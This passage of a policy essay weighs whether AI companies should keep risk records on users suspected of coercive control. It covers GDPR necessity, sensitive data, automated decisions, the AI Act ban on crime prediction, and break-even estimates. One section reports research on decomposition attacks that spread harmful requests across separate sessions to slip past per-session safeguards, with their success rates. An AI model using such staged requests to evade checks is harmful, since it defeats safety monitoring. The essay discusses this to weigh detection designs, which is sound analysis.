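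Researchers disagree about how well the ordinary mode protects people. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system, filled with invented medical conversations. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and they were almost never wrong when they claimed success. Fewer conversations were vulnerable when the dataset was larger.

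Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London test its published results, and they spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. The company considers an attack of this kind possible, but far too difficult for what it would gain. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit doesn't rule it out, because opening the tool to outside researchers gives more people the knowledge and the motive to try. The audit is reassuring about the data already published, but it didn't test an attacker who interferes while a study is under way. An abusive partner would know far more about his target than one symptom, but he would need technical skill, and her conversation would have to be in the sample.

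Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. For stronger protection, a company could publish only totals and add a small random amount to each, so that nobody could tell whether one person's conversation was included. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees of this kind are difficult to apply to written descriptions. Such guarantees are much easier to apply to a number, such as how many users dropped a request after the agent asked whether their partner knew.

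That number would let a company compare two versions of the question without keeping any user's answer. The company could not tell from the number whether the people who gave up were controlling users or discouraged carers. To find out, it would have to ask carers and survivors who volunteered to test the agent.

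## Whether the gain justifies the record

A company that keeps risk records should be able to show that keeping less would not serve the purpose. This is close to the legal test in the European Union and the UK, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process personal data only as far as its purpose requires. Reading a message counts as processing even if the company stores nothing, so designs that keep less also need a legal basis, but the company has much less to justify.

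### The necessity test

The CJEU, the EU's highest court, applied the test in case C-184/20 in 2022. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission had to put most of each declaration online, including their partners' names. The Court held that such a measure is necessary only if no less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the aim just as effectively. The commission said it had too few staff to check every declaration, but the Court did not accept a lack of resources as a justification.

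The Court also compared publishing the declarations with checking them privately. For most of the data, it found that the benefits of publication could not offset the extra intrusion. A safety note that only a few systems can read is far less intrusive than a public web page, and an AI company is not a public authority. Even so, a regulator could make the same comparison between a risk record and a check that keeps nothing.

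Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5 of the GDPR, a company has to state why it collects data and can't then use it for an incompatible purpose. The controlling user let the agent read his partner's calendar so it could set an alert. If the company also wants to use that request to assess him for controlling behaviour, it should tell users in advance.

Data minimisation would keep the sister's name out of the record, because detection only requires a record that the user declined an invitation on his partner's behalf. The principle is harder to apply to the carer. His wife's diagnosis is the kind of detail a company should avoid storing, but without it the record is misleading about him, and Article 5 also requires personal data to be accurate.

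Storage limitation conflicts with Magnet's design, in which a 1 never turns back into a 0. A company would have to justify how long it kept each entry, which is difficult when the monitoring may have stopped years ago. Replacing the user's name with an account number wouldn't solve this, because the company can still match the number to him.

### Sensitive data and suspected offences

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, sex life, sexual orientation and several other matters unless an exception applies. In C-184/20, the CJEU held that this protection extends to data that reveals such facts indirectly. For example, a partner's name can disclose a person's sexual orientation.

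Article 9 doesn't list controlling someone or being controlled, so a bare 111100 may fall outside it. A note such as "User monitors his husband's spending" falls within it on the Court's reasoning, because it discloses both men's sexual orientation. A note that the carer's wife has dementia also falls within it. The exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest set out in law, but not a company's ordinary business interests. The carer can consent only for himself. The company can't ask the controlling user's partner for consent without telling her what it suspects, and the user may be reading her messages.

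A suspicion of control fits more naturally under Article 10, which covers criminal convictions and offences. The text, reprinted in The DPO Centre's *Article 10*, permits such processing only under official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. It doesn't mention suspicion. In the UK, however, the category can include suspicions and allegations, according to the data protection regulator's guidance, ICO's *What is ‘criminal offence data’?*

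An alert labelled "coercive control, high severity" would almost certainly count as criminal offence data in England and Wales. Even an ordinary memory, such as "User asked for a weekly list of card payments", probably becomes offence data once the company files it as a sign of control.

According to the ICO, a company without official authority must meet one of the conditions in the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. One condition covers preventing or detecting unlawful acts, where this serves a substantial public interest. Another covers safeguarding, but it includes adults only if they need care and support and therefore can't protect themselves. The safeguarding condition would fit the carer's wife better than the controlling user's partner.

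### Automated decisions and impact assessments

Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay, and lenders used its scores to decide on loans. The Court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this rested on a factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to object before it applies, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

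Asking the carer a question would not significantly affect him. Reporting him to the police might, and so might closing his account if he relies on the agent to manage his wife's care. A decision reviewed by humans falls outside Article 22 only if the reviewers actually make it. If they approved nearly every flag, a court could rely on SCHUFA to treat the flag itself as the decision, although that case concerned a score that one company passed to another.

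When Article 22 applies, people are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. A company using Magnet could easily provide this by telling a user that he had matched four of six tactics, but a controlling user would then know which four to avoid. The UK has since relaxed its version of Article 22, and the strictest limits there now apply mainly to decisions based on sensitive data.

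A company would almost certainly have to carry out an impact assessment under Article 35 before it started keeping risk records, because it would be profiling people on a large scale and handling sensitive or offence data. It would have to describe the system, assess whether the system was necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. It would also have to seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate. For a risk record, those consulted should include survivors and carers' families, since many of the people described have no account.

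These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), published on 21 October, announces the member states' negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the member states support a single EU list of high-risk processing and an exception, with added safeguards, for sensitive data used in developing and operating AI. The exception could weaken the obstacle in Article 9, but it wouldn't by itself make a risk record necessary.

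### The affected person's right to know

The GDPR also gives rights to the affected person. Article 14 normally requires a company that obtains data about someone from another source to tell them within a month and say where the data came from. Article 15 lets the person ask for a copy of the data.

Her right to notice and her right to a copy of the record could each put her in danger, because her partner may see the notice or the copy first. The company has to check the identity of anyone who asks for a copy, but he could impersonate her, since he may know her date of birth and have access to her passport.

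He also has a right to access his own data. The company may withhold parts that would harm other people, but a reply with an obvious gap could make him suspicious.

Article 14 has an exception for cases where a notice would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, and a company might use it to avoid notifying her. That would avoid a badly timed message, but she could not correct a note she did not know about.

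The member states' position would let companies refuse some requests made with "an abusive intention". But Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of a person who sends many similar requests solely to harm the company. A man who sends one polite request to find out what his partner has said about him would probably still get an answer.

### The AI Act's ban on predicting crime

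Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban doesn't apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

Detecting control counts as profiling, since the legal definition includes automated evaluation of people's behaviour. It is less clear whether the detector relies "solely" on profiling. Anyone with the logs can verify the requests, but the carer's identical requests have no link to a crime. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* states that any other elements in the assessment must be substantial and meaningful to take a system outside the ban. In one of its examples, a tax authority's system would normally fall under the ban partly because it relies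 on inferred information that is hard to verify.

The ban mainly targets law enforcement. The Commission doesn't think it covers a private company that profiles customers for its regular operations and safety without trying to predict a specific offence, so a detector that detects monitoring and prompts a question is probably outside the ban. A score that predicts which users will assault their partners is much closer to what the ban covers, particularly if the police asked for it.

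The Commission says the ban may also apply to private companies that are legally required to assess people's risk of committing specific offences, such as banks checking for money laundering. If a country required AI companies to identify likely abusers, the companies would need verifiable facts and a human assessment for each person they identified.

The Act separately bans certain kinds of social scoring. The Commission would allow online platforms to profile users for safety if the data are relevant and the consequences are not disproportionate to the user's misbehaviour. That would give little protection to a company that bans the carer, because he hasn't misbehaved.

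Amendments in July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the EU AI Act, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) describes the rules on prohibited practices as otherwise generally unchanged. Early in 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no regulator had announced any action under Article 5, so the Commission's interpretation remains largely untested.

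### Extra cases and extra false flags

The necessity test compares keeping a record with the best design that stores less data. The only available figures for this comparison are Isak and Dressman's, which concern phishing kits and petrol bombs. The table applies them to a million users, assuming that 1% are controlling someone.

| Detector | Real cases found | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
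|---|---|---|---|
| Session by session, nothing kept | 4,500 | 17,700 | 20% |
| Magnet's inventory | 7,500 | 35,400 | 17.5% |
| Added by keeping the inventory | 3,000 | 17,700 | 15% |

The inventory finds 7,500 people, only 3,000 more than a check that keeps no record would find. For each additional person it finds, it also flags about six more innocent users. The additional flags are therefore less reliable than those from the check that keeps no record.

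These figures are very uncertain. The estimate of 17,700 extra false flags is based on a difference of three test cases, assuming the test set was evenly split. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 50,000, and the number of extra real cases could be between about 2,000 and 4,000.

The estimate also leaves out people who resemble controlling users. Suppose the million included 20,000 carers, and each detector flagged them at the same rate as controlling users. Keeping the inventory would then add nearly eight false flags for each extra real case detected.

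The comparison also depends on how good the lighter design is. In the same experiments, attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time in a single prompt, 26% when spread over one conversation and 37.4% when spread across separate sessions. But results varied greatly between models, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced nothing on the petrol-bomb checklist under any of the three methods. Keeping a history helps little if the agent already refuses each part of the request. An agent won't refuse to read a calendar, but it can ask whether the calendar's owner agreed. Isak and Dressman's session-by-session detector did not ask this.

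### A break-even condition

The record is worth keeping if the good it does outweighs both the extra mistakes and the risk of exposure:

extra cases found × harm averted in each > extra false flags × cost of each + number of records × chance of exposure × cost of exposure

The detector creates far more records than flags because it has to store something about everyone who triggers even one tactic. If that is 300,000 of the million users, the company would hold about 100 records for each extra case it found. If each record had a 1% chance of reaching a partner, a thief or a litigant, then each extra case would come with about six false flags and, on average, one exposed record.

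The 1% is invented. The real chance would be low for a user who lives alone, but much higher for a survivor whose partner knows her passcode. A theft could also expose every record at once, so a company might have no trouble for years and then harm 300,000 people in one night. Only the exposure that the risk record adds should count, though. If a survivor's ordinary memory already mentions a refuge, a thief who steals that memory learns about the refuge with or without a risk record.

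The condition leaves out some effects that are hard to estimate. Survivors might tell the agent less, and some users might behave better because they know it is monitoring them. The condition also adds up harms to different people, as if rescuing one woman could compensate another whose partner found her record. Anyone who rejects that trade would require a gain much larger than the condition's minimum.

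### How the response changes the answer

How much harm the agent prevents depends on what it does after flagging a user and on whether that user can get the same help elsewhere. If half of the controlling users it refuses turn to another tool, the refusals prevent only half as much harm, but the company still has all the records.

The next table uses invented values to show how much this matters. One unit is the harm of wrongly refusing a carer's request, such as an evening of extra paperwork. A needless question does a hundredth of a unit of harm, a mistaken police report does 100 units and an exposed record does 50. Each entry is how much good the response would have to do on average in an extra real case, if it worked, to justify the record.

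| Response | Nobody switches | Half switch | Nine in ten switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| Refusal | 55 | 110 | 550 |
| Police report | 630 | 630 | 630 |

Asking a question inconveniences innocent users very little, but the company still holds the same records, with the same risk of exposure. To justify keeping those records, a question therefore has to do almost as much good as a refusal would. The records would also add very little, because an agent that checks each request on its own could ask the controlling user about the calendar in week 1, whereas an agent using the records wouldn't flag him until week 6.

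The agent usually isn't the only practical way to watch someone. A man who can't get a spending list from one agent can ask another, or open his partner's banking app. A refusal could do more good if he had no practical alternative, for instance because the agent managed every account in the house. But where the agent does have unusual access to her accounts, letting her withdraw that access would protect her better than keeping a file on him, provided she can do so safely.

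Switching to another tool wouldn't undo a police report, so the figure stays at 630. Preventing a killing would be worth far more, but the figure is an average over all 3,000 extra cases, and few of those people would be about to kill someone. The inventory can't identify those few, and a police visit might make things worse for some partners. About six innocent people would also be reported for each extra real case.

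A narrower record is much easier to justify. Suppose a user says in one session that he will kill his girlfriend if she leaves, and in another asks for her new address. A check of the second session alone would miss the threat, so a short note recording it would give the agent information that the lighter design can't. If one user in 10,000 made such a threat, the company would hold 100 notes instead of 300,000 records. At a 1% chance of exposure, it would expect to expose one note, compared with 3,000 records. The note should quote what he said, name her only if necessary and expire after a fixed period.

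### What the interested groups want

McGlynn and colleagues, who campaign on violence against women, want companies to do much more. They criticise firms that don't proactively search for breaches of their own rules. They call for an AI Safety Act that requires risk assessments specifically covering violence against women and girls, and for a new offence of deploying a dangerous chatbot without taking all reasonable steps to prevent harm. They also support the End Violence Against Women coalition's proposal to make the British media regulator's guidance on such violence mandatory.

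None of this requires a risk record. A company can search for violations as they happen and test its agent on requests to track a partner. But a company facing prosecution might decide that "all reasonable steps" included keeping a file on every suspicious user, so a law of this kind should state whether it does. The law should also cover people who aren't users, because the affected person usually isn't one. McGlynn and colleagues, in summarising the offence, give the example of harm to a chatbot's users.

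Organisations that support survivors have long put confidentiality first. American services funded under the Violence Against Women Act generally can't release information that identifies a survivor without her informed, written and time-limited consent, unless a law or court requires it. The National Network to End Domestic Violence, a coalition of such services, advises them to collect as little information as they need. The consent rule doesn't bind AI companies, but a risk record would fall well short of it because the affected person has usually agreed to nothing.

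Privacy advocates worry more about the general power to process data. The campaign group noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the member states' position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. According to noyb, as reported in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, companies using AI would be presumed to have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data, including data about people who have never been their customers. The affected person has often never been a customer. In its earlier *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, welcomed signs that the member states would drop proposed changes to Article 22.

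Some privacy proposals would still allow detection. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that doesn't represent the OECD's view, suggests that assistants could delete conversations automatically after three months. It also suggests extending protections like those for legal and medical records to conversations with AI, and making companies publish how often they open users' histories. The controlling user's five tasks took eight weeks, so a company could detect his pattern within the three-month limit.

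Isak and Dressman make the strongest case for keeping a history. They argue that monitoring will have to follow what users accumulate over time, and suggest that the same method could help users who are victims, for example by recognising a crisis that develops over months. They also call memory a "double-edged sword" because it makes misuse easier to check for but increases the risk if someone compromises it.

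Providers' published positions mostly concern other dangers. OpenAI defends short, temporary notes for acute risks such as suicide and violence, which are fairly similar to the narrow note about an explicit threat. Anthropic has defended keeping logs to catch attacks spread over many requests, but has moved to relax this for some business customers. A provider extending either approach to coercive control would need to publish how many carers and survivors it wrongly flagged, and how many more controlling users it found than a check that kept no records.
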